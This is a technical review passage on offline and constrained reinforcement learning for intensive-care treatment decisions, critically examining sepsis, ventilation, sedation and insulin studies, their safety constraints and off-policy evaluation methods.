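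*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment* (Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi, 2024) compared DeepVent's method with a new one, ConformalDQN, on 29,270 ventilated patients from MIMIC-IV. It used the same three settings as DeepVent and a similar reward. DeepVent's printed formula rewards a rise in the APACHE II score, which indicates a sicker patient, whereas ConformalDQN's rewards a fall. DeepVent's formula is probably a misprint.

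ConformalDQN filters treatments without changing their estimated values. A second network estimates how likely clinicians are to choose each treatment. The researchers used 2,927 patients held out of training to find a probability cut-off that would let through the clinician's actual choice about 85% of the time. The policy picks the highest-valued treatment above that cut-off. This filter is similar to BCQ's, except that ConformalDQN sets the cut-off with a statistical technique called conformal prediction.

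The 85% describes what clinicians did and does not measure whether it helped. It is also an average over patients similar to those used to set the cut-off, so it may not hold for unusual patients. When no treatment passes the cut-off, the policy chooses the highest-valued treatment from the unfiltered list. This is most likely when the network cannot predict what clinicians would do, so the least familiar patients can lose the filter's protection. It would be safer to ask a clinician to decide when no treatment passes.

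| Policy | Estimated value | Survival rate inferred from the value |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.491 | 74.9% |
| DeepVent's method (CQL) | 0.581 | 81.7% |
| ConformalDQN | 0.639 | 83.9% |

The two higher survival rates are estimates. The researchers grouped physicians' estimated values into ranges, calculated actual survival in each range, and used the range that contained each policy's average estimated value. CQL's estimated gain over physicians was 0.09, compared with 0.24 in the original DeepVent study. The two figures are not directly comparable because the database and the length of training had changed, but the drop suggests that such estimates are fragile.

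Eghbali and colleagues also reported that ConformalDQN's values had a stronger negative correlation with mortality than CQL's (−0.563 against −0.429). This shows that its critic was better at identifying patients who were likely to die, but a critic can do that well without correctly predicting which ventilator setting would help them.

For the out-of-distribution test, the researchers selected 5,942 patients with at least one initial measurement in the top or bottom 1%. The average values of ConformalDQN and CQL stayed below 1, and DDQN's did not. However, the training, validation, calibration and test sets include all 29,270 patients, so the selected patients seem to have come from these sets, and about 60% of them would have been in the training data. The test also selected patients for extreme measurements rather than for rare treatments, which are where extrapolation error arises.

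### Two vasopressors and five ways to describe a dose

*Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) applied CQL to septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low, using data from MIMIC-IV and eICU, a multi-hospital database. The policy decided whether to give vasopressin and how much norepinephrine, up to 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The reward was +10 for survival and −10 for death, with a small penalty for drug use at each step.

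The researchers wanted recommendations that clinicians could act on, since suggesting tiny dose changes undermines trust. They compared policies that recommend exact norepinephrine doses with policies that choose among 3, 5 or 10 dose bands, and with stepwise policies that adjust the current dose. The stepwise policies could raise or lower the dose in steps of 0.05, by at most 0.1 or 0.2 at a time.

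Stepwise changes of up to 0.2 did best, with a "survival improvement probability" of 25.1%, compared with 6.3% for exact doses and 6.4% for ten bands. This number is the share of the policy's estimated values that exceed the clinicians' average, minus 50 percentage points, so it does not measure a change in survival.

The estimates come from the same critic used to choose the treatments. A policy that picks whatever its critic rates highest will almost always score better than clinicians on that critic's estimates, even if the critic is wrong. The size of the apparent gain may reflect only how much the critic's errors vary between treatments.

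The best-scoring policy also had α = 0, which turns off CQL's penalty. It gave vasopressin 97.3% of the time, compared with 38.8% for clinicians. Its norepinephrine choices matched the clinicians' in 11.7% of cases, about the same as choosing at random among the nine possible steps. A version with a recurrent network to track the patient's history and a small penalty matched them in 17.4% of cases.

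Results for the stepwise policies show how sensitive the recommendations were to α:

| α | Vasopressin use, changes up to 0.1 | Vasopressin use, changes up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.6% | 97.3% |
| 0.0001 | 12.4% | 31.3% |
| 0.001 | 82.9% | 62.0% |
| 0.01 | 45.9% | 38.7% |

Vasopressin use jumps up and down as α rises, rather than moving steadily towards the clinicians' 38.8% as it should if α simply controlled how cautious the policy is. The settings list a single random seed, so some of the jumps may come from chance differences between training runs. Whatever the cause, a hospital could not rely on a policy whose use of a major drug changes this much after a very small change in training.

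### Choosing α without a simulator

Kumar and colleagues adjusted α automatically for robots and fixed it for games, and they could test the results in both cases. With hospital records, researchers have to rely on estimates to choose α. Kondrup and colleagues tried five values from 0.05 to 2 and chose 0.1.

That number would be of little use in another study, because the right α depends on the units of the reward. Suppose the sepsis state with six lucky survivors had 300 records, 161 of them for the common treatment. With μ uniform over 25 treatments and rewards of ±100, α would have to exceed about 8.4 for the common treatment to have the higher estimated value. With rewards of ±1, the threshold would be about 0.084.

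A single α also has to work for states with very different amounts of data. The deduction depends on the share of patients who received a treatment, not on their number. The high dose for the invented patient loses 11.5 points whether two of 100 patients received it or 200 of 10,000, although data from 200 patients would be enough to estimate its effects quite accurately. The theory of Kumar and colleagues allows a smaller α as records accumulate, but an α low enough for well-documented states may be too low for states with few records.

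Choosing α by the policy's estimated value favours too weak a penalty, since weaker penalties generally leave higher estimates, while choosing it by agreement with clinicians favours too strong a penalty. For some conditions, *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains CQL on stored data and then tests the policy on simulated patients. Researchers could use such tests to compare values of α instead, provided the simulator reproduces both the benefits and the harms of each dose.

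Too much caution leads a policy to copy existing practice. In *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, Wanjari (2026) argues that this happened to IQL on MIMIC-III sepsis records, and proposes a variant called Geo-IQL. For every recorded combination of state and treatment, Geo-IQL measures the average distance to the ten most similar combinations. It leaves the reward unchanged for the 30% with the smallest average distance and lowers it for the rest, with larger reductions at greater distances.

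Geo-IQL matched clinicians' doses 64.2% of the time, compared with 68.7% for IQL, so neither policy was simply copying. In the last few steps of each stay, Geo-IQL matched them more often than IQL did (86.4% against 75.0%). Wanjari treats this as a sign of quality, but the stays include patients who died, and matching their final treatment does not show that the treatment was good. The critic's value estimates were 0.014 higher for Geo-IQL's choices than for the clinicians' and 0.017 lower for IQL's, but Wanjari measured no patient outcomes. The distance penalty also shares CQL's main limitation. A harmful treatment incurs little or no penalty if clinicians often give it, because it has many close neighbours.

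Caution does the most harm where the best treatment is uncommon. Suppose a hospital gives patients like the invented one no propofol 20% of the time, the low dose 10%, the medium dose 68% and the high dose 2%. The reward is the true score, but the few patients on the high dose happened to avoid harm, so the estimated value of that dose is 0. With uniform μ, the policy picks the high dose for any α below about 2.5 and the medium dose for any α above that. It never picks the low dose, which is the best one.

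## Constrained Markov decision processes: a ceiling on expected harm

Unlike the restrictions covered so far, a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) measures harm directly. It adds a *cost*, a number that measures harm at each step, and sets a ceiling on the expected total cost. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

### Reward, cost and budget

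A CMDP has states, treatments and rewards like any other reinforcement learning problem. It also has a cost function c(s, a), which gives the harm from treatment a in state s, and a budget κ (kappa). In the offline version, as *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, the algorithm looks for the policy that solves:

maximise E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H ]

subject to E[ c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H ] ≤ κ

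H is the number of steps, and E is the average over patients and the random outcomes each might have. If the cost is 1 for every hour of low blood pressure and κ is 2, patients may spend an average of up to two hours with low blood pressure. Researchers can also use several costs, each with its own budget.

For the invented seizure patient, suppose the reward is still the negative of the seizure burden, and the cost is the harm from sedation: 0 for no propofol, 5 for the low dose, 20 for the medium dose and 60 for the high dose. With a budget of 10, the best solution gives the low dose to two thirds of patients and the medium dose to one third:

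Average harm = 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 20 = 10

Average seizure burden = 2/3 × 20 + 1/3 × 10 = 16.7

The CMDP's true score is −26.7, compared with −30.1 for clinicians and −25 for the best possible policy. With the same flawed reward, the best KL penalty improved on clinicians by only 0.4 points. The CMDP improves on them by 3.4 because its designer supplied the information missing from the reward.

| Budget | Doses | Seizure burden | True score |
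|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None for everyone | 40 | −40 |
| 5 | Low for everyone | 20 | −25 |
| 10 | Two thirds low, one third medium | 16.7 | −26.7 |
| 20 | Medium for everyone | 10 | −30 |
| 40 | Half medium, half high | 5 | −45 |
| 60 | High for everyone | 0 | −60 |

Any budget between about 3.3 and 20.1 gives a better score than the clinicians', so the designer does not have to find the ideal number. The clinicians' average sedation harm, 9.3, is a natural starting point, and a policy with that budget would score −26.4.

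### Adjusting the price of harm

The most common way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian method, which puts a price λ (lambda) on harm and adjusts it during training:

1. Train the policy to maximise reward minus λ times cost.
2. Estimate the policy's expected cost.
3. Raise λ if the cost is over budget and lower it if there is slack, but never below zero.
4. Repeat.

The third step is usually λ ← max(0, λ + η × (cost − κ)), where η (eta) sets how fast λ changes. The table uses the invented patient, with a budget of 10 and η = 0.01.

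| Round | Price λ | Best dose at that price | Harm | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | High | 60 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | Medium | 20 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 0.60 | Medium | 20 | +0.10 |
| 4 | 0.70 | Low | 5 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 0.65 | Medium | 20 | +0.10 |
| 6 | 0.75 | Low | 5 | −0.05 |
| 7 | 0.70 | Low | 5 | −0.05 |
| 8 | 0.65 | Medium | 20 | +0.10 |

From round 5, the method repeats a cycle of one medium dose and two low doses. The average over each cycle is exactly the solution above. But a researcher who stops after round 8 and keeps the latest policy would give every patient the medium dose, at twice the budgeted harm. A policy that changes gradually can settle on the right mixture, but it may also keep oscillating.

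For a fixed weight on harm, the method is the same as subtracting weighted harm from the reward. A limit on expected harm is still useful because a doctor can more easily say how many hours of low blood pressure are acceptable than how much seizure activity one such hour is worth. Treatment also changes more gradually with the limit than with the weight. Lowering the weight from 0.67 to 0.66 moves every patient from the low dose to the medium one, while a small change in the limit moves only a few.

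Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel introduced in 2017, is designed to keep the policy within the limit on expected cost throughout training. At each update, it predicts how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then chooses the one that raises predicted reward most while keeping predicted cost within the limit and the new policy close to the current one. If the policy already exceeds the limit, CPO reduces the cost first. The predictions are approximate, so small violations can still occur. CPO also needs fresh data from each new policy, which on a ward would mean trying every intermediate policy on patients. Medical researchers therefore run it in a simulator built from old records.

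### Which patients bear the harm

With a budget of 10, a third of the invented patients receive 20 units of harm and the rest receive 5. The policy meets the limit because the average is 10. The patients are identical, so chance alone decides who gets the heavier sedation.

According to *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for running chemical plants, CMDPs usually satisfy their limits only on average, which is "typically insufficient for most engineering systems". Hospitals should arguably require at least as strong a guarantee as chemical plants.

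A limit on average harm can also allow large harms to a minority. Suppose only one in six patients in a unit has seizures, and the others need no propofol. If the budget of 10 applies to the average over the whole unit, the policy can give every seizure patient the high dose, which causes 60 units of harm, because the average is then 60 ÷ 6 = 10. No more than a sixth of patients can suffer 60 units or more without pushing the average above 10.

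The alternatives are to limit each patient's expected harm, to limit the probability of serious harm (a *chance constraint*), or to forbid serious harm (a *worst-case limit*). To compare them, suppose the low dose causes 50 units of harm in 10% of patients, the medium dose causes 50 units in 40%, and neither dose harms the rest. The average harms are still 5 and 20 units.

| Limit | Doses | True score |
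|---|---|---|
| Average harm across patients of at most 10 | Two thirds low, one third medium | −26.7 |
| Expected harm of at most 10 for each patient | Low | −25 |
| At most a 15% chance of harm above 10 for each patient | Low | −25 |
| At most a 5% chance of harm above 10 for each patient | None | −40 |
| No harm above 10 in any patient | None | −40 |

A stricter limit on harm is not always safer. A worst-case limit would rule out most of intensive care, because nearly every useful drug occasionally causes serious harm. Limiting each patient's expected harm works best in this setting, but it requires good estimates for individual patients, which are harder to get than an average over thousands.

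A chance constraint also has to specify the period it covers. If a patient has a 95% chance of staying safe in each four-hour step, and the steps are independent, the chance of staying safe for all 18 steps of a three-day stay is only 40%. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, apply the limit to the whole course of treatment, including the time between decisions, when a patient can deteriorate without the policy responding. Their method sets a stricter limit at each decision, with enough margin to keep the patient safe with high probability until the next decision.

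### Estimating harm from old records

An offline algorithm cannot observe the harm a new policy would cause, so it has to estimate it. It usually trains a second critic, which predicts future cost in the same way that the first predicts future reward:

Q_c(s, a) = E[ c + γ · Q_c(s′, a′) ]

Here a′ is the action the policy chooses in the next state. The cost critic is as prone to extrapolation error as the reward critic, but its estimates are dangerous when they are too low, because a budget steers the policy towards treatments whose cost is underestimated.

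Suppose again that neither of the two recorded patients on the high dose came to harm. The estimated harm of that dose is then 0, so the policy gives it to everyone, whatever the budget. The true average harm is 60, six times a budget of 10. The Lagrangian method cannot correct this, because the estimated harm never exceeds the budget and the Lagrange multiplier stays at zero.

A cautious estimate of cost errs on the high side. If a researcher applied CQL unchanged to the cost critic, it would underestimate the cost of rare treatments and make them look safer than they are.

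Discounting can also hide harm, because a policy can stay within a discounted budget by delaying an injury instead of preventing it.

### Choosing what to count as harm

Low blood pressure is an obvious cost to use for propofol, because monitors record it continuously. Suppose the designer counts only this harm, giving the four doses costs of 0, 0, 2 and 10, and leaves out other harms of deep sedation, such as infections. A budget of 10 then allows the high dose for everyone, with a true score of −60. Halving the budget to 5 still gives 37.5% of patients the high dose and the rest the medium dose, for a true score of −41.3, much worse than the clinicians' −30.1. Both policies meet their budgets, so these poor results can occur even with perfect estimates.

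In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tested a cost designed to cover every known loophole. A simulated robot moves around a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. It can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and a sensor counts both as clean. When Osei trained the robot on the sensor reading alone, it put no dirt in the bin and hid two pieces under the rug.

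Osei then added a cost of 1 each time the robot covered dirt, and another 1 if it was still carrying dirt at the end. In this small world, those are the only ways to raise the sensor reading without delivering dirt, so the gain in the reading always equals the dirt delivered plus the cost. The weight on this cost stayed fixed at 2 throughout training. The new policy covered no dirt and delivered two of the four pieces, with the same final sensor reading as before. Its total cost was 1, so it must have been carrying a third piece at the end.

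Besides having the cost, the second robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's performance fell back towards that of the original. The cost may have removed the incentive to cheat, but the robot apparently needed examples to learn to clean honestly.

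Osei also shows that a hard cap of K cheating events per episode would guarantee that the dirt delivered is at least the sensor's gain minus K. Unlike a limit on average cost, this guarantee would hold in every episode, though Osei did not train a robot with such a cap. The guarantee depends on knowing every way to cheat. Osei defined the cost using exploits already found, in a world with six possible actions. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a drug policy could improve a measurement while injuring the patient.

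### Costs from clinical guidelines

Hospitals have written rules that reflect long experience of what goes wrong. Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, used rules based on the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international set of treatment guidelines. A decision counted as a violation if it broke a rule, for example by giving high-dose vasopressors before enough fluid, or by continuing aggressive fluids after the patient had stabilised. The constraint allowed violations in an average of 10% of decisions.

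They added this limit to IQL, which learns only from the values of recorded treatments, and trained it on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. The policy chose among nine combinations of fluid and vasopressor every four hours. One version used only measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. The other also used clinical notes and the timing of tests and notes, since clinicians monitor sicker patients more closely.

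| Policy | Estimated value | Decisions that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.528 | 7.9% |
| IQL, measurements only | 0.591 | 18.2% |
| Constrained IQL, measurements only | 0.582 | 7.8% |
| IQL, with notes and timing | 0.679 | 13.1% |
| Constrained IQL, with notes and timing | 0.662 | 5.3% |

Both unconstrained policies broke the rules more often than clinicians did, apparently because many recorded treatments with high estimated values also broke them. For the policy with notes and timing, the limit cut violations from 13.1% to 5.3% and reduced the estimated gain over clinicians from 0.151 to 0.134.

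The final violation rate of 5.3% is well below the 10% budget. The unconstrained policy broke the rules more than 10% of the time, so the Lagrangian method should have lowered the penalty until violations rose to about 10%. The penalty was probably too high, or violations were more common in training than in testing. The result shows that penalising violations reduces them, but not that the method can hold them at a chosen rate.

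The small loss of value is uncertain. The reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death, 13.2% of patients died, and the discount factor was 0.99 over at most 18 steps. The clinicians' average return must therefore have been at least about 0.60, but Liang and colleagues estimated it at 0.528. Their estimate was off by at least 0.07 for treatment that patients actually received, so the same method cannot reliably measure a difference of 0.017 between two policies that have never been used.

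Guideline violations also don't always harm the patient. Some of the clinicians' 7.9% may have been good decisions, such as giving a vasopressor early to a patient whose failing heart could not cope with more fluid. A limit on the average allows some of these exceptions, but they count towards it in the same way as mistakes.

### Costs inferred from clinicians' records

Writing a cost function by hand requires someone to decide in advance what is dangerous for each kind of patient. Inverse constrained learning instead uses experts' past decisions to try to infer the limits they observe. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) applies this method to sepsis. An earlier learned policy recommended vasopressor doses above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 7.4% of decisions, compared with 2.3% for physicians.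 It also changed the dose by more than that amount between steps 21% of the time, compared with 2.5% for physicians.

Their method needs examples of unsafe treatment, but cannot try unsafe treatments on patients. It generates them in four steps:

1. Train a model on clinicians' records to predict the next treatment, the patient's next state and the reward.
2. Ask the model for a course of treatment with an unrealistically high total reward, and treat the result as a violation.
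3. Train a cost function to give low costs to clinicians' treatment and high costs to the generated treatment.
4. Train a policy to maximise reward while keeping this cost within a budget.

The second step assumes that a policy pursuing an implausible reward will violate the constraints to get it. This is reasonable when the reward is a poor proxy, but the generated treatments may also differ from the real ones because the model makes poor predictions about patients. The cost function would then learn to detect the model's errors rather than danger to the patient.

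A more basic limitation of the third step is that it uses clinicians' treatment as the standard of safety, so a harm that clinicians often cause receives a low cost. An inferred cost is therefore closer to behaviour regularisation than to a direct measure of harm, though it can take the patient's whole history into account.

Fang and colleagues found that patients with higher inferred costs died more often, and took this as evidence that the cost reflects the quality of treatment. But the cost also rose with lactate and organ failure scores, so sicker patients could have had both higher costs and higher mortality because of their illness rather than their treatment.

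The inferred cost eliminated very high doses and sudden changes. A hand-written cost did too, but the resulting policy gave no vasopressor to anyone. With the inferred cost, the highest dose was 0.11 and the largest change was 0.10. Fang and colleagues consider this appropriate rather than overly cautious, but they give the typical range as 0.1 to 0.2. A policy that never exceeds 0.11 would leave many patients in severe shock without enough support. A ceiling on the harm from treatment does not limit the harm from withholding it, and an inaccurate reward may not penalise undertreatment enough to prevent it.

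Another result casts doubt on the reported doses. The typical gap between this policy's vasopressor doses and the clinicians' was 1.13, compared with 0.32 for a policy that never gave the drug. If this policy never gave more than 0.11, its gap could be at most 0.43. The two analyses must have used different scales or different versions of the policy, or one of the figures is wrong.

### Physiological limits and the support of the data

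*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) combined costs for harm with a cost for leaving the region covered by the records. Its method, OGSRL, learned fluid and vasopressor doses for each four-hour step from 18,923 sepsis stays in MIMIC-III. The reward was 1 divided by the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems on a scale from 0 to 24.

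This reward gives more weight to improvements in patients who are already doing well. Lowering a nearly recovered patient's score from 2 to 1 raises the reward by 0.5, about 66 times as much as lowering a very sick patient's score from 12 to 11.

Two constraints on the patient's condition limited how often oxygen saturation fell below 92% and how often urine output fell below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour, a sign of failing kidneys. Both thresholds come from medical guidelines, but checking them relies on bedside measurements, and oxygen readings can be wrong.

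The third cost applied to unfamiliar combinations of patient state and dose. Yan and colleagues estimated how densely the recorded combinations cluster around any point and set a density threshold that a small share of them fell below. Any combination below the threshold was assigned a cost of 1. This cost covers unfamiliar patient states as well as unfamiliar doses, whereas CQL penalises only unfamiliar doses. A policy that always chooses familiar doses can still lead a patient into a state that the records barely cover.

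Because this cost counts events, a limit on its average also limits the share of stays in which an event occurs. If a policy leaves the support an average of 0.05 times per stay, it does so in at most 5% of stays. Discounting weakens this guarantee, so Yan and colleagues recommend a discount factor close to 1.

They also derive how many records the method needs to identify the support reliably, but their main text and appendix give different numbers. With a 5% chance of failure and a margin of one percentage point, the formula in the main text gives 13 records, while the inequality in the appendix implies about 15,000. MIMIC-III has enough records for either, but the proof assumes independent records, and consecutive steps from one patient are not independent. The experiments also used a simpler density estimate than the one in the proof.

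The researchers built a simulator to train the policy with CPO. Given a patient's state and a dose, the simulator predicts the next state from the most similar cases in the records. The researchers compared policies with and without each kind of limit, and measured how much the doses changed on average between steps.

| Policy | Vasopressor change | Fluid change | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
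| No limits | 48.1 | 167,000 | Undefined |
| Physiological limits only | 50.5 | 49,200 | Undefined |
| Support restriction only | 1.24 | 985 | 2.32% |
| Both (OGSRL) | 4.34 | 647 | 1.38% |
| Clinicians | 4.34 | 648 | 6.32% |

With physiological limits alone, vasopressor doses changed almost 12 times as much between steps as the clinicians' did, slightly more than with no limits. If the fluid doses are in millilitres, their average change between steps was 49 litres, which is impossible to give in four hours. Adding the support cost brought both changes almost exactly to the clinicians' levels.

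The physiological limits probably failed because of the simulator. For a dose far above any in the records, it can only predict what happened after the highest recorded doses. Raising the dose tenfold beyond those does not change the prediction, so the estimated oxygen and urine costs stay the same. Simulated patients' readings fell below the thresholds less often with the limits than without them, but the simulator could not represent what such doses would do to a real patient. Limits on harm therefore depend on a support restriction whenever researchers estimate the harm from records.

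OGSRL closely matched clinicians only in the average size of dose changes, and a policy can change doses by the usual amount at the wrong times. Its doses were close to the clinicians' in only 55% of decisions. Adding the physiological limits to the support restriction made little further difference to low urine output. The support restriction alone reduced it by 19.0% compared with clinicians, and OGSRL, which uses both, reduced it by 19.6%.

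Yan and colleagues estimate that OGSRL would reduce mortality by 78%, from 6.32% to 1.38%. They calculated both figures in the same kind of simulator they used to train the policy. If the simulator wrongly predicts that patients do well after a certain dose, CPO learns to give that dose, and the evaluation repeats the error and overestimates survival. The support restriction limits this problem but does not remove it, because predictions can also be wrong for common treatments.

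Confounding is one likely reason for such errors. The policy and the simulator use 13 features of each patient, including oxygen levels, urine output and age but not blood pressure or lactate. Low blood pressure is the main reason to give a vasopressor, so the simulator may fail to distinguish patients in shock from those who did not need the drug, and predict that withholding it saves lives. The policy would also have to choose vasopressor doses without blood pressure data.

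The size of the estimate is a reason to doubt it. The simulations cover at most 20 steps, or a little over three days, and many patients who die that early are beyond help when treatment starts. For the estimate to be right, adjusting two treatments would have to prevent almost four in five of these deaths. The support restriction also did not lower estimated mortality for every algorithm. Adding it to CQL raised the estimate from 4.86% to 5.53%.

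## How well the restricted policies perform

Researchers have so far estimated survival gains only from old records, rather than by treating patients with a learned policy. The off-policy evaluation methods they used all fail in different ways. Tests on simulated patients can be more informative because the policy makes the decisions and researchers can observe the results.

### Reweighting past patients

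Importance weighting gives more weight to past patients whom clinicians happened to treat as the new policy would have. At each step, it divides the probability of the recorded treatment under the new policy, π, by its probability under the behaviour policy, π_b. A patient's weight is the product of these ratios over the whole stay:

w = π(a₁ | s₁) / π_b(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) / π_b(a₂ | s₂) × …

The policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' returns, G:

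Estimated value = Σ wG / Σ w

A few patients often carry nearly all the weight. The *effective sample size* (ESS) expresses how many equally weighted patients would be about as informative:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Three patients with equal weights have an ESS of 3. If their weights are 100, 1 and 1, the ESS is 1.04.

When a policy recommends exactly one treatment at each step, a patient's weight falls to zero if the clinicians disagree with it once. A patient with a three-day stay, divided into 18 four-hour steps, therefore counts only if the clinicians followed the policy at every step.

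| Clinicians' agreement at each step | Usable patients out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 3,972 |
| 90% | 1,501 |
| 80% | 180 |
| 50% | 0.04 |

At 50% agreement, a hospital would need records of about 262,000 patients to expect one usable stay.

Shorter time steps usually reduce the effective sample size (ESS) further. Sun and Tang evaluated their BCQ sepsis policies on about 2,760 test stays. They gave each policy a 10% chance of choosing as clinicians did, so that one disagreement would not exclude a patient from the evaluation. Even so, the ESS was 306 with eight-hour steps and 48 with hourly steps.

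Their validation results also show the danger of picking the policy with the highest estimate. Estimated survival was close to 100% for policies with a small ESS and declined as the ESS rose. Sun and Tang therefore set minimum ESS values, which they had to choose by hand. On the test data, one of the selected policies still had an ESS of only about 2. Its estimated survival rate was 96.9%, compared with 94.1% for clinicians.

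The behaviour policy is also an estimate, and its errors also multiply across steps. If the estimated probability of the recorded treatment is 10% too low at each of 18 steps, the patient's importance weight will be 6.7 times too high.

Restricted policies are easier to evaluate than unrestricted ones because they stay closer to what clinicians did, but a penalty does not guarantee enough overlap. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports an ESS of 93.6 out of 44,894 patients for a CQL policy that chose drugs to prevent blood clots after a stroke. That is 0.21%, far below the commonly recommended minimum of 10%.

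*Doubly robust* methods start from a model's prediction of the return and use importance weights to correct its errors. This usually makes the estimate less variable, but Riachi and colleagues point out that the correction still depends on the effective sample size. Gottesman and colleagues tried four importance-weighting methods on sepsis records, two of them doubly robust, and considered all four unreliable for that task.

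### Predicting returns with a second critic

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which Kondrup and colleagues used for DeepVent, avoids importance weights. It trains a critic by repeatedly moving its estimate for each recorded treatment towards:

r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

FQE uses the treatment that the policy under evaluation would choose in the next state, s′, whereas Q-learning would use the highest-valued treatment there. The policy's estimated value is the critic's average prediction for patients at the start of their stays.

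FQE learns from every record, but Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, acknowledge that it is prone to extrapolation error.

Suppose a hospital has records of 100 patients like the invented seizure patient, only two of whom received the high propofol dose and escaped harm by luck, and the policy gives everyone that dose. If the reward is the true score, both methods estimate the policy's value as 0, when it is really −60. With importance weighting, the ESS of 2 is a warning that the estimate may be unreliable, but FQE has no such built-in warning. If the reward is seizure burden alone, both methods give the policy a perfect score however many records there are, because they measure only the reward.

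A third method tests whether patients did better when their clinicians' treatment was closer to what the policy recommended. It is the weakest of the three, because differences in severity alone can produce a link between agreement and outcomes. Importance weighting and FQE at least compare treatments given in similar recorded states.

Luo (2025), in *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, re-examined reinforcement learning for sepsis using several kinds of off-policy evaluation and argued for comparing learned policies with simple rules and ordinary prediction models. If a rule such as always giving the lowest dose also appears to beat clinicians, the evaluation is probably flawed.

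### Changing the reward used for evaluation

In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) tested whether policies still looked good when the definition of success changed. They used records of 1,118 intensive-care admissions for Covid-19 in the Netherlands. Every hour, a policy chose a range for each of two ventilator settings, PEEP and oxygen concentration.

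One part of the reward tracked oxygen and carbon dioxide exchange during the stay, and the other depended on survival, length of stay and where the patient went after discharge. The researchers trained models with six weightings of the two parts, ranging from 0.25 to 8.

The researchers trained 69,120 models and derived two policies from each, giving 138,240 in total. One policy in each pair always chose the settings with the highest estimated value. The other, restricted policy could move PEEP and oxygen by only one level from their current settings, and could recommend stopping ventilation only from certain settings. The researchers called this limit "king-knight", after the chess pieces.

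In the first evaluation, 17,182 policies, or 12%, performed well. The researchers then evaluated each of these under the five weightings it had not been trained on. Of these policies, 9,635 passed, while the good results of the other 44% depended on a particular weighting. The published counts combine restricted and unrestricted policies, so they do not show whether the restriction made a policy more likely to pass.

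This test is useful for rejecting fragile policies, but passing it is weaker evidence that a policy is good. Changing the weights cannot reveal a harm that neither part of the reward measures. Every evaluation also used the same patients, so a policy that did well by chance in one could do so in the others.

Chance could easily have affected the results, because the researchers compared 138,240 policies on about 335 test admissions. The average stay lasted 12.8 days, or about 307 hourly decisions. Even if clinicians agreed with a policy on 99% of decisions, they would have followed it throughout in fewer than 5% of stays of that length, or about 15 of the 335. The researchers used MAGIC, an estimator that combines importance weights with a model's predictions. It works better for long stays than importance weights alone, but only to the extent that the model is accurate.

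Roggeveen and colleagues also inspected individual models. One ranked in the top tenth and had positive results under every weighting, but it assigned an unusually low value to one combination of moderately high PEEP and very high oxygen. They thought this bias could rule it out for clinical use and concluded that off-policy evaluation is not enough on its own.

The one-level limit also prevented the restricted policy from recommending a sudden large increase in support, which a patient whose lungs fail quickly may need. The clinician's choice sometimes had a higher estimated value than anything the policy was allowed to recommend.

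### A trial on simulated patients

In a simulator, researchers can compare an off-policy estimate with how the policy actually performs. Frost and colleagues did this for insulin, using a simulator of type 1 diabetes that US regulators accept as a substitute for animal studies before some human trials. They wanted to know whether dividing records into equal time steps makes the learned policies worse, and whether off-policy evaluation would detect it.

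The researchers divided 30 virtual patients (10 adults, 10 adolescents and 10 children) into 18 for training, 6 for validation and 6 for the final test. Each simulated stay lasted up to 48 hours, but ended early if glucose fell below 10 or rose above 600 milligrams per decilitre. The reward reflected the danger of high and low glucose, with a large penalty if the stay ended early.

The researchers trained a program by trial and error in the simulator to stand in for a clinician, and chose a version that reached about 70–80% of its best performance. This left the offline algorithms room for improvement. The program changed the insulin rate at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours, and the researchers recorded 10 million ten-minute steps.

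They then prepared the recorded data in four ways:

- **Natural timing** kept the actual interval between decisions.
- **Interpolated data** treated every ten-minute step as a separate decision, even when the insulin rate had not changed.
- **Two-hour bins** averaged the measurements and insulin rates within each two-hour period.
- **Four-hour bins** did the same over four hours, a common choice in sepsis research.

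With natural timing, the algorithms discounted future rewards by elapsed time. If the next decision came Δt steps later, they multiplied its value by γ^Δt, rather than by γ regardless of the interval.

The researchers trained CQL, IQL and a plain imitation policy 50 times on each version of the data. They then used each policy to treat the six test patients and compared its average return with FQE's prediction.

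| Training data | CQL and IQL compared with the clinician stand-in | FQE's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Natural timing | Much better | Fairly accurate |
| Interpolated | IQL slightly better, CQL no better | Fairly accurate |
| Two-hour bins | No better | Much too high |
| Four-hour bins | Worse | Much too high |

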